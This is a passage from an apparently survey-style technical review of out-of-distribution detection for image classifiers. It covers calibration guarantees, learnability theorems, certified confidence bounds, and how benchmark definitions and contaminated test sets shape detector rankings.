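The sum in C allows for any dependence among the scores, which matters because they all come from the same input. The factor 1 + ε is a margin against an unlucky calibration set. With five scores, α at 5% and ε at 1, the detector flags an input if the smallest p-value is below about 0.22%, the second smallest is below 0.44%, or so on up to 1.1% for the largest. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ. The required size depends on δ and increases as ε gets smaller, but a smaller ε also makes the detector more sensitive.

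Adding the scores would be simpler, but changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose two scores are independent standard normal variables on ID inputs, and an OOD source raises the average of one by 1 and lowers the average of the other by 1. The distribution of their sum stays the same, so at 5% false alarms a detector based on the sum catches 5% of the OOD inputs. Testing the scores separately, with C = 1 because they are independent, catches about 17%. If the source raises both averages by 1, the sum catches 41% and the separate tests catch 32%.

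Magesh and colleagues applied the procedure to networks trained on CIFAR-10. They combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers, Gram scores, and an energy score computed from the network's class scores. Gram scores measure whether correlations between features fall outside the range seen in training. The table shows the share of OOD images each method caught with a DenseNet at a 10% false-alarm rate.

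| OOD images | Mahalanobis, last layer | Gram | Energy | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93% | 90% | 42% | 95% |
| ImageNet | 83% | 80% | 95% | 97% |
| LSUN scenes | 84% | 82% | 97% | 98% |
| iSUN scenes | 83% | 81% | 95% | 96% |

The combination is more reliable than any single score, although much of its advantage comes from the earlier layers. Combining only the Mahalanobis scores of four layers already caught between 93% and 96%. The 5,000 calibration images came from the training set, so if the network also learned from them, they would not be exchangeable with new images. The measured false-alarm rates still stayed within the limit in every setting tested.

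Magesh and colleagues give no guarantee for the catch rates. They say that none is possible without prior information about the OOD distributions.

### Why no detector catches every alternative

A detector divides all inputs into those it flags and those it accepts. Rearranging the training distribution's probability within each group, without moving any between groups, produces a different distribution, but the detector flags the same fraction of it. If the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it catches 5% of OOD inputs when they come from this new distribution.

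Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a version for scores that covers all thresholds at once. They rearrange the training distribution's probability among inputs that have the same score. This gives a different distribution with the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. The construction works whenever different inputs can share a score, even if the score comes from a perfect model of the training distribution.

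In one example, ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. The OOD source draws a point from the same distribution and moves it onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the centre. The point (3, 4), for instance, moves to about (3.54, 3.54). ID points almost never fall on that line, so checking whether x₁ equals x₂ would identify every OOD point. But density and typicality depend only on distance from the centre, which has the same distribution for ID and OOD points, so neither score can separate them.

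The proof also applies to scores computed from features, because these are functions of the input. It does not show that such alternatives occur in practice. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers have to specify which OOD distributions they care about before comparing detectors. A likelihood ratio is defined against one such alternative and is the best score only against that one. An engineer with samples from that alternative can also measure the catch rate on it, but the result does not carry over to other sources.

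### When ID data are enough to learn from

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study detection when the alternatives are restricted. They consider a family of pairs, each with an ID and an OOD distribution. An algorithm receives samples only from the ID distribution and chooses a detector from some class, such as all networks of a certain size. Detection is learnable if, as the sample grows, the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error the class allows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

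If the family contains all possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial class of detectors. One cause is overlap between the two distributions. Suppose 10% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them, and the rest are easy to tell apart. Whether it is better to accept or reject inputs in that region depends on how common OOD inputs are.

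| Share of inputs that are OOD | Errors if the detector accepts the region | Errors if it flags the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% of all inputs | 9.9% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

ID samples contain no information about this share, however many are collected. Fang and colleagues derive from this the necessary condition that a single detector come as close as the class allows to both the lowest error on ID inputs and the lowest error on OOD inputs. When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, no detector can meet this condition if the class includes one detector with zero error on ID inputs and another with zero error on OOD inputs. Accepting every input makes no errors on ID inputs and flagging every input makes none on OOD inputs, but no detector can both accept and flag an input in the shared region.

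OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Ordinary classification is learnable if the class of candidate classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can divide into two groups in every possible way. Networks of a fixed size normally have this property. Fang and colleagues prove that it is not enough for OOD detection, even without overlap, if the detectors can accept infinitely many inputs and any input could turn out to be OOD. A useful detector has to accept some inputs it never saw in training, and an OOD source may produce exactly those.

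They find several conditions under which learning is possible:

- The number of possible inputs is finite and the class of detectors is large enough. Digital images meet the first requirement, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images in CIFAR-10's format. With a single ID class, the detectors must include almost every way of dividing those images into two groups.
- A gap of at least τ separates all ID inputs from all OOD inputs, and the input space is bounded and includes its boundary, as the range of pixel values does. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues then approaches the best possible error as ID data accumulate.
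- Neither source can concentrate its inputs in a tiny region, because the density of an equal mixture of the two has fixed upper and lower limits. The class must also contain a perfect detector and must not be too flexible.

The gap condition fits far-OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with the training data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is learnable.

The theorems apply to whatever vector the detector receives, whether pixels or features, but their conditions can be true in one space and false in the other. For example, an encoder may separate cats from house numbers when pixel distance does not, or it may remove the separation between cats and dogs.

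### What a weaker kind of learning rescues

Fang and colleagues require a single rate of improvement for every pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learning and compare it with a non-uniform version, in which the algorithm draws ID samples until it has enough for an accurate detector. The algorithm eventually stops, but the number of samples it needs depends on the ID distribution, and nobody can bound it in advance.

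The table shows which assumptions suffice when ID and OOD inputs never coincide.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size τ | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID or OOD density changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
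| ID region is convex and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Under the weaker standard, far-OOD detection is therefore possible when the ID region has no known size limit. Detection is also possible in two cases where OOD inputs may lie arbitrarily close to ID inputs, but not in general. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if the only assumption is that ID and OOD inputs never coincide, every algorithm has an average error of at least α(1 − α) for some ID-OOD pair, where α is the share of inputs that are OOD. If half of the inputs are OOD, this lower bound is 25%.

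Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when a perfect detector is learnable. It uses the class of detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, which has a VC dimension of only 1. If the OOD source always produces the excluded number, a perfect detector exists, but a learner can't tell from a finite ID sample which number to exclude.

If a known gap τ separates ID from OOD inputs, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training input and flag everything else. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training inputs fill the ID region. If the ID region is known to be convex, the detector can accept every weighted average of the training inputs and flag everything else. This fails if, for example, 99% of ID inputs lie on the edge of a disc and 1% inside it. However many training inputs there are, their weighted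 averages touch the edge only at the training inputs, so the detector rejects 99% of new ID inputs. The method works if the ID inputs have a density, because the edge then has probability zero.

These results make it less surprising that detectors work on benchmarks, but an engineer can't use them to work out how many images to collect. That number can grow exponentially with dimension. If ID inputs filled a cube and the gap required ten cells along each side, there would be ten cells to fill in one dimension and 10³⁰⁷² in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional pixel space. Real photographs occupy far less of that space, but the engineer would still have to know τ. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap can appear in the features of a suitably trained network, which also have fewer dimensions. The assumption is then about the encoder as well as the data.

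### Low confidence far from the training images

Some guarantees put an upper bound on a classifier's confidence within a particular region of input space. Researchers developed them because Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as almost any input moves away from the origin. Dividing the class scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't change this limit.

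Hein and colleagues also proved that a different kind of network behaves well. A radial basis function network computes each class score from terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training image xₗ. All the terms vanish far from the training data, so the class scores become equal. For K classes, every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

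r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( a / log(1 + Kε) )

where a measures how much the weights of the classes differ. With ten classes, γ = 1, a = 10 and ε = 0.01, confidence is at most 11% beyond a distance of 2.2. The distance is the ordinary one between pixel vectors.

In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), Meinke and Hein gave ReLU networks a similar guarantee by adding densities on the input. They fitted 100 bell curves to the training images, giving a density p, and another 100 to a large collection of web photographs, giving a density q. The model's probability for class y is

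P(y | x) = ( c_y(x) · p(x) + (λ/M) · q(x) ) / ( p(x) + λ · q(x) )

where c_y is the classifier's softmax probability, M is the number of classes and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs. Where p is much larger than q, the classifier's answer stands. Where q is much larger, every class gets about 1/M.

The guarantee requires the curves in q to be wider than those in p, so that q falls more slowly with distance and eventually becomes much larger than p. For a one-dimensional example, suppose p and q are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and there are ten classes and λ = 1. If the classifier is 100% confident everywhere, the combined confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4. In thousands of dimensions, p is far higher than q near the training data, so the combined confidence can stay high there.

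Meinke and Hein considered ordinary pixel distance a poor measure for images and used a Mahalanobis distance on the pixels instead. The change raised the error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.6% for the ordinary classifier to 5.8%.

This repair does not cover nearby images. A hundred bell curves are too crude to separate photographs of unfamiliar animals from photographs of familiar ones, so q may not exceed p on the unfamiliar ones. Pixel values also have a bounded range, so the guarantee may take effect only at distances that no image can reach.

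*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class. It proves that, for ReLU networks, this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data, so this guarantee also covers only distant inputs.

### Certified bounds around an OOD image

Meinke and Hein could also limit confidence throughout a ball around a given input by comparing the highest possible p in the ball with the lowest possible q. They computed the largest ball around each random-noise image within which their ten-class model's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 11%. None of the balls contained training or test images. They then searched each ball for the image that other detectors would score as most in-distribution. The table gives AUROCs for detectors on CIFAR-10.

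| Detector | Random noise | Most familiar image found near the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance on features | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Training against altered outliers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meinke and Hein's model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three detectors that detected noise almost perfectly rated the altered noise as more in-distribution than real photographs. The comparison favours Meinke and Hein's model, because its guarantee determined the balls. But it shows that a detector can have a high AUROC on a set of images and still fail completely on images close to them.

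The fourth detector in the table, from Hein and colleagues, is trained by searching for confident predictions near outliers and lowering their confidence. This worked well on CIFAR-10, but the search can miss cases. On CIFAR-100, a search after training still found confident predictions near 3.5% of the noise images.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) calculated a limit on confidence instead of searching for the worst case. They allow every pixel value to change by up to ε and work out, layer by layer, the range that each number in the network could take. For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ has the value 0.4 when x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. If ε = 0.01, its highest possible value is 2(0.51) − 3(0.19) = 0.45 and its lowest is 2(0.49) − 3(0.21) = 0.35. The ranges at the last layer limit how far one class score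 can exceed another, and this limits confidence. In a ten-class problem, if no score can exceed another by more than 1, confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%.

Training then lowers this limit on outlier images. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way was guaranteed to have confidence below 22.7% on every image within ε = 0.01 of a chimpanzee photograph, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty. A classifier trained with outlier exposure also had low confidence on the original photograph, but it became overconfident on an altered version within the same range.

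The distance here is the largest change to any single pixel value, and 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as a new camera angle. It also applies to only one image at a time. Bitterwolf and colleagues can compute the limit for a new OOD image, but no theorem ensures that it will be low. Forcing down the limit for outliers that resembled the training images also made the classifier less confident on real ID images, so they did this only for the easier outliers.

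The calculation also becomes too loose in deep networks. According to Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, the shallow networks it required reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They therefore apply it to a separate small network that estimates the probability that x is ID, and leave the classifier free to have any architecture. If that probability can't exceed u anywhere within ε of the image, the combined confidence for K classes is at most

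1/K + u · (K − 1)/K

With ten classes and u = 0.2, the limit on confidence is 28%. A restriction on the small network's last layer also prevents overconfidence far from the data, so one model has both kinds of guarantee. Meinke and colleagues give no guarantee for altered ID images, and u is low only where the small network has learned to recognise OOD inputs.

### What distances between features imply

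The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of zero on altered noise shows that a large feature distance at one input doesn't guarantee a large distance at nearby inputs. That guarantee requires the upper Lipschitz bound, a known limit L on how much the encoder can stretch distances.

Suppose L is 10, the detector flags inputs whose features are more than 2 from the nearest training features, and an OOD image's features are 5 away. A change of size δ in the image brings its features at most 10δ closer, so the detector still flags the image after any change smaller than 0.3. If L were 58, the limit for the ten constrained blocks in the earlier example, the guarantee would cover only changes smaller than about 0.05, and if L were unknown, there would be no such guarantee.

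By the same bound, unfamiliar features imply an unfamiliar input. With L = 10, an image whose features are 5 away from all training features must be at least 0.5 away from every training image. Familiar features imply a familiar input only if the encoder also limits how much it shrinks distances, and trained encoders often don't, as with the dogs that shared features with cats.

Feature distance has one advantage over softmax confidence far from the data. The encoder of a ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so as an input is scaled up, its features eventually move along a straight line. Their Mahalanobis distance to every class then grows without limit and the detector flags the input, unless the features stop changing, as they do when an input moves along x₂ in the two-coordinate example. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues doesn't have this advantage because it rescales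 the features, which removes the growth.

| Promise | Space | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| At most α false alarms on average | Input or features | A fixed score, and new ID inputs exchangeable with the calibration inputs |
| At most α false alarms for one calibration set, with probability 1 − δ | Input or features, with several scores | The same, and enough calibration inputs |
| Better than chance on every OOD distribution | Neither | Impossible |
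| Error approaches the best possible as ID data grow | Whichever space the detector uses | Restrictions on the distributions in that space, such as a known gap |
| Nearly equal class probabilities far from the data | Input, by scaled pixel distance | An outlier density wider than the ID density |
| Low confidence on all slightly altered versions of an OOD image | Input, by largest pixel change | A low computed limit for that image |
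| An alarm that survives small changes to the input | Features | A known limit on how far the encoder stretches distances |

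## Which changes should raise an alarm, and what benchmarks assume

A detector can keep to its false-alarm limit on ID data and still flag changes that its users don't care about. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner. Contrast and noise differ in every image, but the patients have the same diseases as before. In input space, the new images come from a different distribution, so they are OOD. If the encoder discards these differences, the new images' features resemble those of the old images, and a feature-space detector accepts them. An error-based detector should also accept them, as long as the classifier still makes the right diagnosis.

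Much of the dispute over definitions is about such cases. Li and colleagues would usually prefer a model that copes with images from another hospital to one that only flags them. Mondal and colleagues want detectors to catch covariate shifts because such shifts can make a network unreliable. According to Anthony and colleagues, covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and no universal boundary separates the two. For example, a tumour stays visible under a slight blur but not under a heavy one, although the patient's diagnosis is the same.

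The right response also depends on the kind of change. A technician might recalibrate the classifier for a new scanner, while an unknown disease needs a doctor. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores of existing detectors can distinguish kinds of change. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the scores separated ID from OOD images well, but the scores of different OOD types, such as flipped photographs and pictures of butterflies, overlapped heavily. Jaziri and colleagues also point out that some changes are hard to detect in pixel space and others in feature space. Adversarial attacks barely alter the pixels but strongly alter the features, while a few added black pixels can be plainly abnormal in the image but barely change the features.

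### Detecting a shift and coping with it

Engineers often train classifiers on shifted, cropped and recoloured copies of each image so that these changes don't affect the prediction. If this training works perfectly, the prediction contains no sign of the changes, which is why Li and colleagues consider it a mistake to use the same predictions to detect them.

In their experiment, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on images with covariate shift by over 10% compared with ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. The experiment used one architecture and one outlier set, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems. The loss comes from changing the classifier, so a separate detector that works on the pixels or on another network's features does not affect the classifier's accuracy.

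*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) proposes a metric called outlier-aware accuracy that covers both goals. It gives credit for every accepted image that the classifier labels correctly and for every flagged image that is both shifted and misclassified. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 ordinary photographs and 60 of 100 photographs taken at night.

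| Detector | Images that earn credit | Outlier-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 + 60 | 0.70 |
| Flags exactly the night photographs | 80 + 40 | 0.60 |
| Flags exactly the misclassified night photographs | 80 + 60 + 40 | 0.90 |

A perfect detector of the shift does worse here than no detector, because it rejects 60 correct answers to prevent 40 errors. The metric still depends partly on the source of an image, since flagging one of the 20 misclassified ordinary photographs does not improve the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the metric over all thresholds and got 0.66 for an ordinary classifier with softmax confidence and 0.62 for one trained with outlier exposure.

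A covariate shift can also hide a semantic one. Bad weather, for example, changes how both known and unknown objects look. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that when both groups undergo the same shift, detectors that rely on the training distribution fall to an AUROC of about 0.5 on ImageNet-based tests. A detector that is very sensitive to weather may therefore miss an unfamiliar object in the rain.

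### What a test set rewards

Researchers decide which changes a detector should flag when they choose the test images. Detectors can score well by using features related to content if the OOD images show new classes in a familiar style, or by reacting to low-level detail if the OOD images are corrupted copies of ID images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a third design, the full-spectrum benchmark, in which altered images of known classes count as ID, so detectors score worse if they react to the alteration.

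Wang and colleagues observed this difference inside a network. They trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation at several depths. Images of the other six classes produced activations similar to those of ID images in the early layers and differed only in later layers. Some images from other datasets, such as house numbers, already differed in the early layers, and some of these became more similar to ID images in later layers. This may be why the best layer for a detector depends on the kind of shift.

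Their study mainly aimed to compare OOD detection with open-set recognition. The two fields have nearly the same goal, but OOD researchers usually test on images from other datasets, while open-set researchers test on withheld categories. Methods that did well on one kind of test generally did well on the other. On small images, outlier exposure performed best. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it raised the average AUROC over six OOD sets from 0.94 to 0.99.

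That lead disappeared in tests on larger images that measured the two kinds of shift separately. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50, counting every shifted image as OOD. The highest class score is taken before the softmax. The last two columns use the harder of two sets of new classes, and the last column uses bird species as the ID set.

| Training and score | Corrupted ImageNet | Drawings and other renditions | New ImageNet classes | New bird species |
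|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 0.646 | 0.805 | 0.750 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary, highest class score | 0.679 | 0.867 | 0.751 | 0.793 |
| Outlier exposure with scenes, highest class score | 0.618 | 0.805 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Outlier exposure with web photographs, highest class score | 0.641 | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.703 |

Outlier exposure made most results worse. Wang and colleagues found that it works well when the training outliers resemble the test outliers, which is hard to arrange for a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

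The first two rows show that the choice of test set can determine which score looks better. The highest class score beats softmax confidence by six points on renditions and three on corruptions, but the two are tied on new classes. Wang and colleagues recommend the highest class score and others like it. But a score that is better at flagging drawings is worse for someone who wants the system to recognise a drawing of a dog.

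### New classes without a new style

Most new-class test sets also differ from the training images in style or source, so a high AUROC does not show which difference the detector used. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove the differences in style and source by taking their images from ImageNet-21K, which shares ImageNet's collection process. They then removed classes that overlap with known ones. "Frozen dessert" was removed because ImageNet already includes ice cream, and "viola" because people can't reliably tell a viola from a violin. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

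They also found cases in which the same change could count as either semantic or covariate shift. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class (semantic shift) if the label means "dog", but only a new kind of animal (covariate shift) if it means "animal".

Yang and colleagues compared the effects of style and content using images matched by difficulty. They measured difficulty as an image's distance from its nearest ImageNet photograph, using an encoder trained on a separate photograph collection. At equal distances, several recent detectors were better at flagging artistic renditions of known classes than photographs of new classes. This difference was weaker for softmax confidence.

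Some of this sensitivity does not come from training. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, for which no data are in-distribution. The detectors should therefore have an AUROC of 0.5, and they came close to that on new classes. But they consistently rated blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as less unusual.

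The study then scored the same detectors under both the class-based and the error-based definitions. The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O contains images of new classes from a different source. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of known classes instead of ordinary photographs.

| Score | OpenImage-O, by class | ImageNet-OOD, by class | ImageNet-OOD, by error | ImageNet-OOD against sketches, by class |
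|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.464 |
| Highest class score | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.410 |
| ViM (features and class scores) | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B (reshaped features) | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.263 |

ASH-B beats softmax confidence by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but does slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. Its advantage may therefore have come from differences in source, although the two sets also contain different classes. Every method is below 0.5 in the last column, so each usually gives a sketch of a known object a higher out-of-distribution score than a photograph of an unknown one.

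Softmax confidence and the highest class score swap places between the second and third columns, although both columns count the new-class images as OOD. They swap because the highest class score rates ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets wrong as more familiar than softmax confidence does. This is correct if OOD is defined by class, since the photographs show known classes, but wrong if it is defined by error, since the detector should have flagged them. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, so the highest class score's small gain in new-class detection came from flagging fewer of the classifier's errors.

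### Rankings that depend on the network

The poor results for Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance in that table come from convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. The rankings differ for other networks. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used four ID sets of small images and looked for groups of scores that were statistically tied for best.

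| Images to catch | Best on VGG-13 | Best on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | Scores from class probabilities | Scores from class probabilities |
| Near-OOD | Scores from raw class scores | No consistent winner |
| Moderately distant OOD | Position of the features relative to class averages and boundaries | Error in rebuilding the features from their main patterns of variation |
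| Far-OOD | Position of the features relative to class averages and boundaries | Mostly what remains of the features outside those patterns |

Probability-based scores were best at catching errors on both networks, as Yang et al. and Averly and Chao also found. For OOD images, the best score depended on the network and the distance, so testing one network at one distance can't show that a score is best in general.

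Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distance mostly with CLIP's image features, so their definition of near and far also depends on one encoder's feature space. They note that these distances don't necessarily match the classifier's failures.

They also tried to predict which scores would work from eight measurements of how tightly a network's training features cluster by class. The predictor, fitted on VGG-13 and applied to ResNet-18, shortlisted about eight scores. Using the best score on the shortlist instead of the strongest single fixed choice reduced the gap to the best of all 22 scores by 55% to 80%. Part of this gain comes from picking the best of about eight scores. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was about 36% for near and moderately distant images and 65% for far ones. On 47 ImageNet models, the predictor did no better than a random shortlist.

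### Known objects in OOD test sets

Even a clearly defined test set can contain the wrong images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for objects from ImageNet's own classes in 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet.

| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
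| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others are accidental, as when a photograph labelled "sky" contains an aeroplane.

Benchmarks penalise good detectors when their OOD test images contain known objects. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, so the benchmark counted a missed OOD image. A weaker ResNet-50 did not recognise the pole, and the benchmark counted its rejection of the photograph as correct. On Places, a detector that made no mistakes about content and accepted 95% of images with known objects would still have an FPR95 of about 0.57. On Species, more than 85% of the images that the benchmark counted as wrongly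 accepted by one strong detector contained a known object. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from four popular test sets, detection with softmax confidence improved on all four, and detection with the Mahalanobis score improved more.

This affects several results above. The new ImageNet classes in the comparison by Wang and colleagues come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. ImageNet-OOD is cleaner because its makers selected its classes by hand, but some accidental objects probably remain. Their final review took six hours, which is less than a second per image for a single reviewer. Li and colleagues used striped textures as their main example of OOD images that classifiers label confidently. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, these images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of that confidence was justified.

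A hayfield image from Places is an error in the test set if OOD is defined by class, because it shows a known object that a detector should accept, but not if OOD is defined by source, because the image comes from a different collection than the training data.

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. The best detector they tested was the Mahalanobis score on the features of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which differs greatly from the result on convolutional networks. This detector's performance varied greatly by class. It accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

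They also tested detectors on simple artificial images that any system ought to reject. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. With the transformer, the Mahalanobis score rejected them all too. A broken or covered camera can produce blank images like these. They also defeat some detectors in pixel space, where flows gave single-colour images the highest likelihoods of all.

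### A class left in the training data

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) traced a different fault, beginning with a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The detector switches off random parts of a network, records how the features respond as a list of 77 numbers, and applies a Mahalanobis score to that list. The documents labeled OOD were memos, chosen because they resemble the other classes. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's own ID data included them.

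The detector therefore correctly classified memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. Balachandran deleted memos from the training data, retrained the network and refitted the detectors. The last row shows results for the kind of oracle Li and colleagues used, trained on the 77 numbers.

| Method | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switched-off parts | 0.326 | 0.911 |
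| Mahalanobis on ordinary features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbour on ordinary features | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Supervised reader | 1.000 | 0.985 |

When this fault is present, a supervised reader separates the suspect class almost perfectly, because the network learned to distinguish it, while unsupervised detectors do badly. Balachandran looked for this pattern in artificial cases and found 18 of 20 leaks, with one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, only a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set showed the pattern, and that pair is hard but has no leak. The fault is therefore unlikely to explain the standard image results discussed in earlier sections.

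Removing the leak exposed a second problem. Across 19 clean settings with images, text and documents, the unsupervised detectors usually scored lower than the supervised reader, which scored between 0.87 and 1.00. The gap was 0.001 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, 0.02 to 0.10 for most near-OOD classes, and 0.29 for a withheld newsgroup about Mac hardware.

The reader has learned the direction in which the OOD examples differ, so irrelevant features do not mask the shift. Suppose the 77 numbers are independent and standard normal on ID inputs, and OOD inputs shift one of them by 3. A reader that has learned to use only the shifted number has an AUROC of 0.98, while a distance that adds up all 77 squared deviations has an AUROC of about 0.69.

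Balachandran describes these signals as decodable but not detectable, which is slightly too strong. The ordinary Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use the network's features, while the reader uses the 77 numbers, so comparing their results is partly a comparison of inputs. In one setting, the ordinary Mahalanobis score beat the reader, 0.940 to 0.918.

*Testing the Test* (2026) finds a related fault in benchmarks that withhold one class of a dataset. If that class overlaps with the others in feature space, the ranking can reverse for some withheld classes, and the paper calls such a benchmark ill-posed. Li and colleagues described the same kind of overlap when dogs shared the features of cats, but they blamed the features. Which diagnosis is right depends on the definition of OOD. If OOD means having unusual features, the withheld class is not OOD and the benchmark is at fault, but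 if it means belonging to a new class, the encoder is at fault.

### Scoring the same inputs three ways

Most benchmark rankings provide little evidence about which definition is right, because each benchmark is already built on one. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful. Ding and colleagues tested the choice of space by fitting the same kind of density model to pixels and to features. Yang and colleagues kept the images and detectors the same but labelled the images by error instead of class, which tests the choice of target. They did not include a density model on pixels or label the images by source.

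A fuller experiment would score the same detectors against three labellings of the same inputs. For example, a hospital could collect scans of known and unknown diseases from its old and new scanners, then train a classifier on the known diseases from the old scanner. It could label each scan by whether the disease is unknown, whether the scanner is new, and whether the classifier fails.

| Scan | By source | By class | By model error |
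|---|---|---|---|
| Known disease, old scanner, right diagnosis | ID | ID | ID |
| Known disease, old scanner, wrong diagnosis | ID | ID | OOD |
| Known disease, new scanner, right diagnosis | OOD | ID | ID |
| Known disease, new scanner, wrong diagnosis | OOD | ID | OOD |
| Unknown disease, either scanner | OOD | OOD | OOD |

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the labelling could matter. There are 900 scans of known diseases, 600 from the old scanner and 300 from the new one, and 30 in each group are misdiagnosed. Another 100 scans, all from the old scanner, show an unknown disease. The pixel detector flags only the 300 scans from the new scanner. The feature detector flags only 80 of the unknown-disease scans. The confidence detector flags 60 of the unknown-disease scans. Among the known-disease scans, it flags 20 misdiagnosed ones from each scanner, plus 10 correctly diagnosed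 ones from the old scanner and 20 from the new one. Each cell gives the share of OOD scans caught, then the share of ID scans wrongly flagged.

| Detector | By source | By class | By model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 75% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 19% / 32% |
| Features | 20% / 0% | 80% / 0% | 50% / 0% |
| Confidence | 25% / 5% | 60% / 8% | 63% / 4% |

Each detector catches the most under one labelling, so a study that reported only one column could recommend any of them. These shares depend on the mixture of scans, so the real experiment should also report the alarm rate for each of the five groups. It should include a likelihood ratio, with its alternative distribution chosen before the test, and repeat the comparison with several encoders and retrained classifiers. Whoever prepares the scans would have to check that no unknown disease appears in the training data and no known disease appears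 in the unknown group.

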